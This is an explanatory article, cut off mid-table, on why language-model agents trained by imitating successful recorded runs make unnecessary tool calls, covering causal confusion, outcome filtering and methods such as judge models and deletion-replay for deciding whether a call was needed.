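# Unnecessary tool calls in language-model agents trained on recorded runs

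## How agents learn to use tools from recorded runs

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until it stops. A tool call is an action that runs something outside the model, such as a web search, a file read or a test run. Agents make many unnecessary tool calls. They look up facts that the model could have stated, reread files, rerun tests on unchanged code and finish with checks whose results they already have. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, describe agents as calling tools indiscriminately, with every unnecessary call adding fees and waiting time.

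Many of these agents learned to use tools by imitation. Developers record runs, keep the successful ones and train a model to reproduce them. A run's success shows that its tool calls were enough to complete the task, but not which ones were needed.

### One short run

A model needs a program around it, called the scaffold, to open a file or start a test. The scaffold supplies the prompt and the tools, carries out each call and returns the result in a fixed form. Many authors call it a harness, and *SIA* (2026) treats the two words as equivalent. The set of tools can be small. The coding agent in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) has six tools, which list a directory, search, read lines of a file, replace text, run the tests and submit.

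Suppose such an agent receives a bug report that a calendar library puts 1 January in the wrong week. On the first turn, the model writes a sentence of reasoning (the week calculation is probably in `weeks.py`) and a call to read lines 40 to 80 of that file. The scaffold returns the lines. On the second turn, the model writes that the code starts the week on Sunday, although the documentation specifies Monday, and calls the edit tool with the old line and its replacement. The scaffold confirms the change. On the third turn, the model runs the tests, which all pass. On the fourth, it submits the solution, and the run ends.

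A trajectory is the record of a run: the task, the reasoning and tool calls of each turn, the results of those calls and the final answer. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* specifies fields for the agent's message, its reasoning, the name and arguments of every call, the result, and the number of tokens used (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Nous Research's *Trajectory Format* describes an open agent that saves its runs as training data, with completed and failed conversations in separate files. Neither format has a standard field for whether a call was needed.

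### From records to a trained agent

The model that produces the trajectories is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of the usual sequence in *Marathoner*. They built programming tasks from code changes on GitHub and had a strong teacher, Kimi K3, attempt them in three different scaffolds. Each trajectory scored 1 if it passed every unit test and 0 otherwise, and only those that scored 1 were used for training. This method is called outcome filtering because it selects trajectories by their final result, regardless of the steps that led to it.

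A model can also learn from its own recorded runs. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an open model that attempted each task ten times, after which the developers kept 6,548 successful trajectories. One pass of training on these raised the model's success rate from about 11% to about 20% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues scored by hidden tests. The model's main weakness had been badly formatted commands, so much of what it needed to learn from its successes was how to format a call correctly. Any wasteful habits in those trajectories were ones the model already had before this training.

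Outcome filtering helps, but how much depends on the tasks. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares students trained on all of a teacher's runs with students trained only on the successful ones. On one task set the scores were nearly equal, at 56.0 and 56.4. On a harder set, the students trained only on successful runs scored 55.4 with less than half the data, while those trained on all runs scored 53.2.

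The filter also keeps accidental successes and repeated file views. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) examines successful coding runs from two teachers. In 7.6% of one teacher's runs and 9.3% of the other's, the agent used up its 100 turns without finishing normally and passed the tests by accident. Of all file views in the successful runs, 6.8% and 8.6%, respectively, returned to content the agent had already viewed. Some of these repeat views may have been useful, but the filter could not distinguish them from unnecessary ones.

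Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the student to reproduce the agent's side of the trajectories. Write a trajectory, task included, as a sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and let $m_j$ be 1 if the agent wrote token $x_j$ and 0 if the token belongs to the task or to a tool result. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_j m_j \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_j m_j}$$

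where $\pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the recorded token after reading everything before it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebDancer*, use a loss of this form to train a web-searching agent. The student reads the tool results as context but does not learn to produce them, since in real use they will come from the tools.

Training treats every action that stays in the training set with $m_j = 1$ as correct. The loss has no term for whether a call contributed to the success. If the agent in the calendar run had run the tests again just before submitting, with no edit since the first time, training would teach the student to imitate that second test call, with the same weight per token as the edit.

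Outcome filtering is the common core of the method, but many developers also adjust the records. *GLM-5* (2026) describes masking the loss on erroneous segments. These segments stay in the text so that the student can see what a correction responds to, but the student does not train on reproducing them. A needless test run normally produces no error, so this kind of mask would not cover it. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) reports that even the raw runs of strong teachers often contain repetition and malformed calls, which its developers clean up by rule. Wu and colleagues go further and use a model to discard trajectories with redundant information.

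Imitation can also start before SFT. *ZGCM-1* (2026) includes agent trajectories in an earlier stage of training, where the model learns to predict the whole text, including tool results. When an agent is compared before and after SFT, the earlier model may therefore already have learned from recorded runs.

Reinforcement learning often follows. The student attempts each task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In Wu and colleagues' version, a correct answer supplies 0.9 of the reward and a valid format the remaining 0.1. Apart from the format share, this is an outcome-only reward, which depends on the final result and not on the number or usefulness of calls. A correct answer therefore gets the same reward after fourteen searches as after four. As a result, reinforcement learning can preserve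 a habit of unnecessary calls that the student learned from the teacher. It can also create such a habit. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for meaningful actions late in a run, which gives their agent a reason to keep working that doesn't come from the teacher's example.

### Superfluous calls, rituals and detours

A superfluous call is one that the agent could have left out without lowering its chance of success, given what it knew at the time. *LAMB* (2026) similarly defines redundant actions as those that reveal nothing new, change nothing that matters to the task and prepare no later step, judged using only information available beforehand. Under this rule, looking into a cupboard that turns out to be empty is not redundant if the agent had no way of knowing it was empty.

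A detour is one or more tool calls that were reasonable at the time and proved unnecessary only in hindsight, such as looking into a cupboard that turns out to be empty. Some detours are long. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, manuscript dated 2027) describes an agent that has to adapt a program to a new release of a library. The agent replaces an outdated function everywhere, runs the full test suite, finds that the change breaks something else, undoes it and writes a narrower fix. The final solution uses none of the first patch, but the agent needed the failure to learn that the patch was too broad. A student model that never sees such episodes may not learn how to recover from similar failures.

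A ritual call is a superfluous call that the agent makes out of habit, at the same point or in the same form, regardless of whether the situation requires it. A single run can show that a call was superfluous, but recognising a ritual takes many runs in which the call occurs at the same point while the circumstances change.

| Kind of work | Superfluous call | Ritual call | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
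| Search | Sending a query again when its results are still at hand | Opening every question with a search, even for facts the model reliably knows | Looking up a plausible candidate who turns out not to fit |
| File reading | Rereading unchanged lines that are still in view | Rereading the file after every edit, although the edit tool has just returned the new text | Reading a likely file that turns out not to contain the fault |
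| Testing | Repeating a reliable test on unchanged code | Running the full suite after every edit, even one that alters only a comment | Testing a suspected cause that turns out to be innocent |
| Final verification | Repeating a check that the finished solution has just passed | Printing the finished file before every submission, whatever the earlier checks covered | Checking a doubtful case that turns out to work |

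A final check is valuable because it might fail, though a check that passes changes nothing in the solution and so looks unnecessary in hindsight. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work through a command line. After reaching a first complete solution, the agents checked it in 99.53% of runs. Between the first complete solution and the final one, the share of correct solutions rose by 25.4 percentage points on average. That gain includes the repairs and all other late work, so it overstates what the checks achieved by themselves. It is still a strong reason not to treat a call as unnecessary merely because agents always make it.

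Failed calls are a separate category. An error may show that a path is wrong or a package is missing, so *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) classes a first reasonable failure as exploration and further attempts without meaningful adaptation as noise. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, give an example from the web framework Django in which an agent ran one test eight times in the same way, without changing its patch, and kept getting the same module error. The first error was informative, but the repeats were unnecessary because the agent had changed nothing that could have removed the error.

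In the same run, the main agent read 105 lines of code that a helper agent had already read. Hu and colleagues count this as waste, and it was for the system as a whole. But helper agents in that scaffold pass on summaries rather than the code itself, so the main agent may never have seen those lines and may well have needed to read them.

The resources a tool call uses don't determine whether it is necessary. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) lists what a test run requires: seconds to minutes of waiting, tokens for the logs that go back to the model, and a working environment with all its dependencies. After a new edit, a test run can be the only way to find out whether the program still works. Rereading three lines of a file takes almost no time or tokens, but it can still be unnecessary.

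Published figures on waste often mix superfluous calls with detours. *JET* (2026) makes an agent answer after each step and counts every call after the agent first reaches its best answer as unnecessary. The agent had no reference answer, so it couldn't know when to stop, and some of those calls were reasonable. In *CARE-PO* (2026), a judge model rated only 5 of the 20 calls in one search run as advancing the task, but the judge had access to the correct answer and the whole run. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses "detour" for waste that the agent could have foreseen and excludes necessary exploration, the reverse of the meaning given above.

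### Which of these calls are copied habits?

*JET* finds the same surplus in the expert trajectories used for training, where the expert keeps exploring after the quality of the answer levels off. Students could plausibly be copying this excess. A known mechanism for such copying is causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on things that accompany success without producing it. The finding does not establish how much of a student's excess is copied.

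Causes other than imitation can produce the same calls. Training may reward them or leave them unpenalised, the prompt may include an instruction to make them, and the model may be poorly calibrated about its own knowledge. The scaffold can also require them. The scaffold with six tools blocks a submission until the agent has run the tests on its latest edits, so running tests before every submission there is not evidence of imitation. Finding a superfluous call in both teacher and student is weak evidence of copying, because both may work under the same prompt and with the same tools. Much better evidence would come from changing the recorded runs while holding the rest of the training and the scaffold fixed, and counting how often the student still makes the call.

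## Why imitating successful runs can teach useless calls

Causal confusion arises because a model trained to imitate an expert learns whatever in the records predicts the expert's next action, including signals unrelated to why the expert acted. When the model later works on its own, it may follow such a signal and act at the wrong time or for no reason. Researchers described this problem in driving and robotics before language-model agents learned from recorded runs.

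### Causal confusion in imitation learning

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well. When they drive, the network without the dashboard drives well and brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only if the brake light is already on. The light is an excellent predictor in the recordings because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. But the light is an effect of braking, so when the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes.

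Giving an imitating network more information can improve its predictions but worsen its behaviour. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game that compared networks with and without information about the car's recent path. The network that received this history predicted held-out recordings better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. Yet it drove only about half as far and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. In their own experiments on several control tasks and Atari games, De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the networks' input. These networks needed many more demonstrations to match the performance of networks without the added input, or never matched it. Low error on held-out trajectories is therefore weak evidence that an agent trained by imitation calls tools for the right reasons.

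Past actions are a common source of such false signals. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a driver who brakes at a red light for many frames, then accelerates when it turns green. A network that repeats the driver's last action predicts every frame correctly except the one where the driver sets off, but on the road it would never move. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can easily recover the past ones from its input.

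They tested this on six simulated robot tasks. After training the imitators, they trained another network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In every task, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error was about three times smaller for the imitator than for the expert on a running cheetah, and almost forty times smaller on a humanoid. Imitators tended to earn less reward the more predictable they were compared with the expert, and some of the imitator cheetahs never started to run.

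A language-model agent can recover its past actions because earlier calls normally stay in its context word for word. The correlation between calls depends on the teacher. A teacher that views the file after every edit produces a very regular sequence of calls, while one exploring unfamiliar code does not.

An expert may also act on knowledge that the record leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without seeing what the expert knew, learns that each box is equally likely to be opened and that a prize always follows. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance of a prize is only one half.

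The error lies in how the model treats its own action. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. For an observer of the expert, the correct inference is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ belongs there because the expert knew $\theta$ when choosing $a$. A model that chose $a$ without access to $\theta$ should leave the factor out, but a model that has only learned to continue expert records keeps it in and so treats its own action as evidence that the action was right.

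Ortega and colleagues show the effect in a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%, and the expert pulls the best arm in 60% of rounds. In two of three sample runs, the imitating model settled on a wrong arm. In one of these, it pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When the researchers removed the factor for the model's own actions, all three runs moved to the best arm.

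These experiments establish the mechanism in simple settings, mostly with small networks. The effect could be weaker in language models, which start imitation with far more general knowledge. It does occur in them in some form, at least under reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted cues that appeared alongside a tool during training but did not make it necessary. The cues later raised needless calls by up to 39%.

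### A useless rerun in 1,000 runs

Outcome filtering, which keeps only successful runs, can make a useless call more common in the training data. Suppose a teacher model attempts 600 easy tasks and 400 hard ones. In 90% of the easy runs and 40% of the hard ones, it reruns tests that have already passed, just before submitting. The rate may be lower on hard tasks because it often runs out of turns. It succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard tasks, whether or not it reruns the tests. The reruns therefore appear in 70% of all runs but about 83% of the successful ones.

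| Tasks | Runs with a rerun | Successes among them | Runs without a rerun | Successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 540 | 432 (80%) | 60 | 48 (80%) |
| Hard | 160 | 32 (20%) | 240 | 48 (20%) |
| All | 700 | 464 (66%) | 300 | 96 (32%) |

Runs with the rerun succeed about twice as often as runs without it, although the rerun does nothing. This is because most runs with a rerun are easy and most runs without one are hard.

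The filter keeps the 560 successful runs, and 464 of these contain the rerun. Its share therefore rises from 70% of all runs to 83% of the training set:

$$P(\text{rerun} \mid \text{success}) = P(\text{rerun})\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{rerun})}{P(\text{success})} = 0.70 \times \frac{0.663}{0.56} \approx 0.83$$

A developer who compares all 1,000 runs might conclude that the rerun helps. The student's training data cannot support that conclusion because it leaves out the failed runs. The rerun is just more common in the runs that remain. The loss also does not distinguish an action that causes success from one that only occurs alongside it. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) makes the general point that next-token training gives the same signal whether one event causes another or both have a common cause.

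Among successful runs, the rerun rate is still 90% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. A student that can distinguish the two kinds of task can learn both rates, and it would then rerun the tests 70% of the time on the original mix of tasks, as the teacher did. If it can't distinguish them, it would rerun the tests 83% of the time on every task, more than double the teacher's rate on hard ones.

The filter adds at most 13 percentage points to the overall rate here, and the other 70 were already present in the teacher's runs. Filtering can also lower the rate. If the teacher reran the tests in 40% of easy runs and 90% of hard ones, filtering would reduce the share of runs with a rerun from 60% to 47%. Teachers that call tools when unsure probably do so more on hard tasks, in which case filtering by outcome would remove a disproportionate number of those calls, including useful ones.

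### Testing whether a step contributes to success

One way to check a correlation like the one between the rerun and success is conditioning, which means comparing runs that are alike in the suspected common cause. In the example, the difference in success disappears when we compare easy runs only with other easy runs and hard runs only with other hard ones. This works only if someone has recorded the difficulty or can estimate it.

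A developer could intervene on the step itself by pausing every run just before submission and tossing a coin to decide whether the agent reruns the tests. Easy and hard tasks would then be spread evenly across the two groups, and about 56% of the runs in each group would succeed. The coin toss would also balance common causes that nobody has thought of.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) applies both methods to agent memory, a store of past experience that an agent consults while it works. One example comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cooling a tomato and putting it on a countertop. Visiting the fridge first had a correlation of 0.62 with success, but this fell to 0.03 when the researchers controlled for task type. Nearly all of the association arose because, in cooling tasks, agents tended both to visit the fridge early and to succeed.

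For the intervention, they replayed runs in the simulator with selected variables fixed. If a common cause produces the association, the association should appear when that cause varies and disappear when it is held constant. They accepted a pair as spurious only when both methods agreed. When the common cause was not recorded, such as the quality of the agent that produced the run, they had to hold a measurable proxy constant instead, which makes the result less certain.

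The study also describes how selection can create false links. If a memory system prefers short runs, for example, it will favour runs with efficient cooling and runs with a lucky pickup location. Among the short runs, the pickup location can appear related to success even though it isn't in the full set. Keeping only successful runs is also a form of selection, so a pattern found only among them needs checking against the failures.

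In these experiments, the researchers put the spurious pairs into memory records and did not change the models' parameters. Giving the model Qwen3.6-27B access to a memory system called A-Mem raised its accuracy on ordinary household tasks from 52% to 76%, but also raised its reliance on spurious pairs with a recorded common cause from 11% to 40%. These results don't show whether SFT on similar records would have the same effect.

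Even a perfect test of the rerun would only show that it is useless, not that the student learned it from the training records.

### Three ways a useless call can reach the student

The simplest reason is that the student copies a wasteful habit recorded in the teacher's runs, which can happen without any causal confusion. If the teacher prints the finished file before every submission, then printing the file is the correct prediction at that point, and a perfect imitator will do it too. *From Patches to Trajectories* describes coding agents as inheriting redundant loops in this way.

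A student model can learn to make useless calls even from a teacher that makes none, if the records don't show when the teacher was unsure. Suppose the teacher answers 100 questions and searches only for the 30 it is unsure about, but the records show only the questions, searches and answers. If nothing in a question indicates whether the teacher was unsure, the student's best prediction is a 30% chance of a search every time. If the student is unsure about the same 30 questions, it will on average search for only 9 of them, and for 21 of the 70 it could have answered unaided. It still makes 30 searches on average, but 21 are unnecessary, and it leaves out 21 that would have been useful.

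In general, let $h$ be the history that the student can see and $u$ what only the teacher knew. The student's best imitation is an average over the possible values of $u$:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(\text{call} \mid h) = \sum_u P(u \mid h)\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\text{call} \mid h, u)$$

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats an average of this kind as the closest an imitator can get to such an expert. It adds that plain imitation can miss even this average when disturbances the expert did not see affect the recorded actions. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) obtains the same average for language models whose teacher sees a reference solution. Training the student further cannot close the remaining gap, because the student does not see that solution.

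Other work on language models supports this explanation, though it doesn't deal with unnecessary calls. *DAPD* (2026) reports that a student became unjustifiably confident when its teacher had extra information, and less so when both had the same information. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a study in which training succeeded when the teacher's extra information was a rule common to all inputs, such as a system prompt, and failed when it was specific to one input, such as the answer to a problem. By that standard, a student could learn an unrecorded instruction to test before every submission, but not the teacher's doubt about one particular date.

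The average rate can also become a fixed rule, because some scaffolds always take the model's most probable output instead of sampling. A student with a 30% chance of searching would then never search. If the teacher had instead been unsure about 60 of the 100 questions and searched only for those, the student would search for all 100.

The student may also learn to base its calls on the actions that precede them. Suppose a teacher views a file after most edits because those edits were complicated. The student could learn the simpler pattern that a view follows an edit, and view the file even after a one-word change. Each call then becomes part of the history that the student uses to choose its next action, so the pattern can reinforce itself.

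Language models have some tendency to repeat earlier actions even without training on trajectories. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave six small models a history that included a failed tool call and its error message. Among four possible next actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Gumaan then replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement to isolate the effect of the call's wording, which accounted for about 83% of the total effect. In a slot-machine game, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) repeated one action up to 100 times in a model's history and found that models favoured the most frequent action even when a better one was in view. Reinforcement learning reduced this bias but did not remove it. A repeated call therefore doesn't by itself show that a student learned the repetition from its teacher.

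Each explanation predicts something different when one part of the set-up changes and the rest stays the same.

| Change | Faithful copying | Hidden doubt | Preceding actions as cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superfluous calls removed from the records | Fewer superfluous calls | Little change, since the teacher's calls were justified | Fewer, if the removal breaks up the regular sequence |
| A confidence estimate added to the records, and the student given its own when in use | Little change | Calls move to the cases where the student is unsure | Little change, unless the estimate predicts calls better than the sequence does |
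| A teacher that knows more and so needs fewer calls | Little change if the habit is the same | Fewer calls everywhere, including where the student needs them | Depends on how regular the new teacher's sequences are |
| A student that knows more | Same number of calls | Same number of calls, more of them superfluous | Same number of calls |
| The same situation reached through different earlier actions | Little change | Little change | Different calls |

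Each of these predictions assumes that only one explanation applies, but one student may show all of them at once. Under each explanation, a student that knows more still makes as many calls as before. An agent that judged for itself whether it needed a tool would make fewer calls as its knowledge grew, though it could still make too many if it misjudged what it knew.

Missing calls are the best sign of hidden doubt, because a student that has only copied a wasteful habit makes too many calls, while one that has averaged over the teacher's doubt also leaves out calls it needed. Wen and colleagues' test for cues from preceding actions can also be used on agents. It measures whether the next call can be predicted from earlier calls alone more accurately in the student's runs than in the teacher's.

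### When the context reveals why the teacher called

The argument from hidden doubt assumes that the student cannot work out why the teacher made a call. But a trajectory includes the task, every earlier result and often the teacher's written reasoning, so the student might learn when the call is needed and make it only then. Ortega and colleagues accept this objection for settings in which the observations reveal the hidden fact. In those settings, the difference between predicting an expert and acting like one becomes negligible.

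This objection is strong for many coding calls. The trajectory shows whether the code has changed since the last test run, so a student can learn to rerun the tests only after an edit, provided the teacher did so. If a student still reruns tests on unchanged code, hidden doubt explains little. If the call comes from imitation at all, the student is more likely copying a habit or responding to a cue from preceding actions.

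The objection is weaker for searches, where the reason for the call often depends on the teacher's knowledge. A model trained on its own recorded runs has the best chance of recovering that reason. It is mostly uncertain about the same facts as when it made the recordings, so its internal state may contain the missing information. A student trained on a larger model's runs has different gaps in its knowledge from its teacher. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training with information that only the teacher has, makes a similar distinction. It describes a camera-only agent that successfully imitated a better-informed one because the images contained the teacher's extra information. When a student cannot recover such information, it learns an average of the teacher's behavior, which is a poor policy.

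Including the teacher's written reasoning in the training records is of limited help in preventing useless calls. If the teacher writes that it is unsure of a date and then searches, the record includes the reason for the search. But in use, the student has to generate that statement itself. Unless the student's own uncertainty determines when it does so, it will express doubt about as often as the teacher did, and will make unnecessary searches that look justified because it wrote that it was unsure when it wasn't.

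The student may also learn to make the call without relying on the reasoning. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) compared actions that agents chose after writing out their reasoning with actions predicted directly from the prompt. Training on reasoning and actions together improved the direct predictions too, and the advantage of reasoning first did not grow during training.

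Even when the reason for a call is fully visible, the student can learn to rely on an easier cue, as in the brake-light example, where both networks could see the pedestrian. A longer context shows the student more of the teacher's reasons but also more of the preceding actions, so it can reduce errors from hidden doubt while increasing errors from copying a sequence. The records help most when they contain the same sequence of actions with and without the condition for the call, because the condition then predicts the call better than the sequence does.

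Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied the case where the history does contain enough information. They returned to the game with five arms and gave every imitator the full history of pulls and noisy feedback. Imitators that learned only from fixed expert records matched the expert in some versions of the game. In others, they picked an arm at random and were still pulling it after 2,000 rounds, so they were right one time in five. Small changes in how often the expert erred, or in how reliable the feedback was, determined which happened. Imitators whose training took account of their own actions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

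The same study found this pattern in two simulated running tasks. Giving imitators the last five steps of history made them worse when they learned from fixed records, but did no comparable harm when an expert supplied the correct actions for situations the imitators had reached themselves. In the game, learning from fixed records also worked over a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's runs then looked more like the imitator's own.

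A tool-using student may therefore call a tool without regard to whether the call is needed, even when its context shows whether it is. After the student's first unnecessary search, its history is one that a selective teacher would rarely have produced, so the recorded runs offer little guidance on whether to stop. Luo and colleagues describe the same limit on learning from recorded runs in their survey of agent distillation, and note that it has turned researchers' attention to collecting the teacher's guidance on histories that the student produces.

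## Deciding whether a call was needed and what it cost

A trajectory shows what happened after a call, but not what would have happened without it. To decide whether a call was superfluous, someone has to make that comparison. *PRISM* (2026), a method for choosing which tools an agent may use, defines it for a whole tool: the tool's necessity is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it, in sandboxes that are otherwise identical. The same definition works for a single call. If $h$ is everything the agent had seen when it made the call, then

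$$N(\text{call} \mid h) = P(\text{success} \mid h, \text{call made}) - P(\text{success} \mid h, \text{call omitted})$$

and the call is superfluous if $N$ is zero or negative. Estimating $N$ directly takes many runs from the same point, so researchers often rely on cheaper tests.

### Rules that catch exact repetition

The easiest check to run is a program that searches trajectories for repeated steps. In *Redundant or Necessary?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) count a step as duplicated if its tool, arguments and result all match those of an earlier step. The result has to match because the same test command can give new information after an edit.

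Such a rule takes almost no compute, but it misses a repeated search if the wording changes slightly, or a repeated file read if the agent uses another command. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule for file reads, counting a read as a repeat if at least 80% of its distinct lines appeared in an earlier read. Neither rule can establish that a repeat was unnecessary, because the agent may have been checking whether a server was back online, or the scaffold may have dropped the first result from the context.

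Repeats can also be a small part of the excess. *DetourBench* (2026) uses tasks small enough for a search program to compute the minimum number of steps to success, and limits agents to one and a half times that number. Of 99 failed runs, 95 reached the limit. Only 7.6% of the steps in those runs were repeats or invalid calls, so a rule that flags exact repeats would have flagged few of them.

### A model as judge

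A language model can read a recorded run and mark the steps it considers unnecessary, including reworded repeats and irrelevant lookups. Hu and colleagues built RedundancyBench to measure how well this works. They ran the model Qwen-3.6-Plus on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, and kept the 200 of 278 runs that succeeded. They then added artificial redundant steps, because the natural ones lacked variety.

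The 200 runs contain more than 8,000 steps, each with a label of necessary or redundant. The redundant steps are of four types:

- duplicated steps;
- abnormal steps, where a call fails by accident, for example because of a network error;
- incorrect steps, which are irrelevant to the task or cannot run properly;
- exploratory steps, such as looking up two flights when the customer wants to cancel only one.

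Simple rules produced the draft labels. Six experts corrected them and then reviewed one another's work, which took about an hour per run.

The judges did poorly at identifying individual redundant steps. They were scored by F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, which penalises both missed redundant steps and false alarms. The best published average was 24.88, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro achieved when given each step with the three before and the three after. It scored 8.20 when given only the step and 22.88 when given the whole run. Judges were better at deciding whether a run contained any redundant step, with a best average accuracy of 70.88%.

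The published averages for GPT-5.4 appear to contain an error. When it read whole runs, its step scores were 21.03 for the airline, 8.03 for the retailer and 57.31 for the telecoms company. The average of these is 28.8, but the published average is 16.69. The best result may therefore be a little higher than the headline number, but it is still low.

Some of the disagreement comes from the labels and the instructions. A failed call or an exploratory lookup may well be a detour, and a judge that excuses detours loses points. The prompt also includes an instruction to mark suspicious steps as redundant, which encourages false alarms. But the task is hard even with the list of correct actions, which raised GPT-4o's score on whole airline runs only from 12.54 to 24.37. Newer models may do better, but a judge's verdict on a single call needs other evidence to support it.

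### Deleting a step and replaying the rest

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, test steps by experiment. They start with a successful run in a simulator such as ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks, and go through its steps in order. For each step, the procedure is:

1. Delete the step and replay the remaining recorded actions.
2. If a later action has become impossible, delete that too.
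3. If the task still succeeds, label the step and the actions that depended on it redundant, and leave them out of all further replays.
4. If the task fails, label the step necessary and put it back.

In one example, the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table.

| Step | Recorded action | Effect of deleting it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Go to drawer 1 and open it (empty) | The task still succeeds | Redundant |
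| 2–3 | Go to drawer 2 and open it (a spoon) | The task still succeeds | Redundant |
| 4 | Go to the countertop, where the knife is | The agent can't take, clean or place the knife | Necessary |
| 5 | Take the knife | The agent can't clean or place it | Necessary |
| 6 | Go to the sink | The agent can't clean the knife | Necessary |
| 7 | Clean the knife | Later actions work, but the knife is dirty | Necessary |
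| 8 | Go to the side table | The agent can't place the knife | Necessary |
| 9 | Put the knife on the side table | The knife is in the wrong place | Necessary |

The order of the deletions matters. Suppose an agent opens a cabinet, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. Deleting only the return makes the task fail, even though the agent never needed to leave the cabinet. The procedure tries deleting the trip to the bathroom first, which makes the return redundant too.

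Replay takes little compute because the actions are fixed and no model has to run, but it requires a simulator that responds the same way every time. The labels also depend on hindsight. The drawer searches, for example, were detours rather than superfluous actions.

A more serious limit is that deleting a call and replaying the rest can't show whether a call that only gathers information was needed. Suppose an agent reads a file, finds the fault and edits line 52. If a researcher deletes the read and replays the rest, the recorded edit still changes line 52 and the task still succeeds, because the replay keeps the decision that depended on the read. Wen and colleagues recognise this problem and label all information-gathering steps necessary by default. Their method therefore doesn't test whether most searches, file reads and test runs were needed.

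Testing those calls requires letting the agent choose its later actions again. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of ten documents from the search results at one step, keeps everything before that step the same and lets the agent continue. Any systematic difference afterwards comes from the missing document, though a single continuation may also differ by chance.

An agent can also compensate for the deletion by repeating calls, so a deletion test has to count the calls that follow as well as the successes. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted old material from the context of two coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One of them, Trae agent, solved 70 tasks when it lost every tool result after two turns, against an average of 74.6 with its full history. That difference could be due to chance, but its median run became 73% longer, and the share of its file reads that repeated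 earlier ones rose to 4.6 times the usual level.

### Removing waste from real runs

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, combine a judge with deletion tests. The study appeared in November 2026 and covers six recent models on customer service, software and general tool-use tasks. A judge model reads each complete run, without being told whether it succeeded, and marks everything in the agent's output that it considers removable. It sorts this material into four kinds:

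- **Restate:** repeating information that is already in the context, such as a policy or an earlier plan.
- **Duplicate-Fetch:** calling a tool for information that the agent already has and that has not changed.
- **Padding:** text that does nothing for the task, such as announcing an action just before taking it.
- **Detour:** exploration that seemed reasonable but proved unnecessary.

The first three make up strict waste, which the agent could have avoided. The judge is instructed to count a test run after an edit as necessary and a second read of an untouched file as a duplicate. It marked about 18% of output tokens as waste, and detours were the largest part for almost every model.

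Zeng and colleagues tested these judgements using runs by Kimi K3, whose full reasoning is visible. They removed the strict waste before a chosen point and let the agent continue from there. MCP-Atlas, the second benchmark below, consists of open-ended tasks with many unfamiliar tools.

| Benchmark | Cut point | Median tokens removed | Share of the agent's earlier output | Solved with the original history | Solved after removal |
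|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% of the run | 350 | 19.8% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50% | 649 | 14.2% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 813 | 15.9% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
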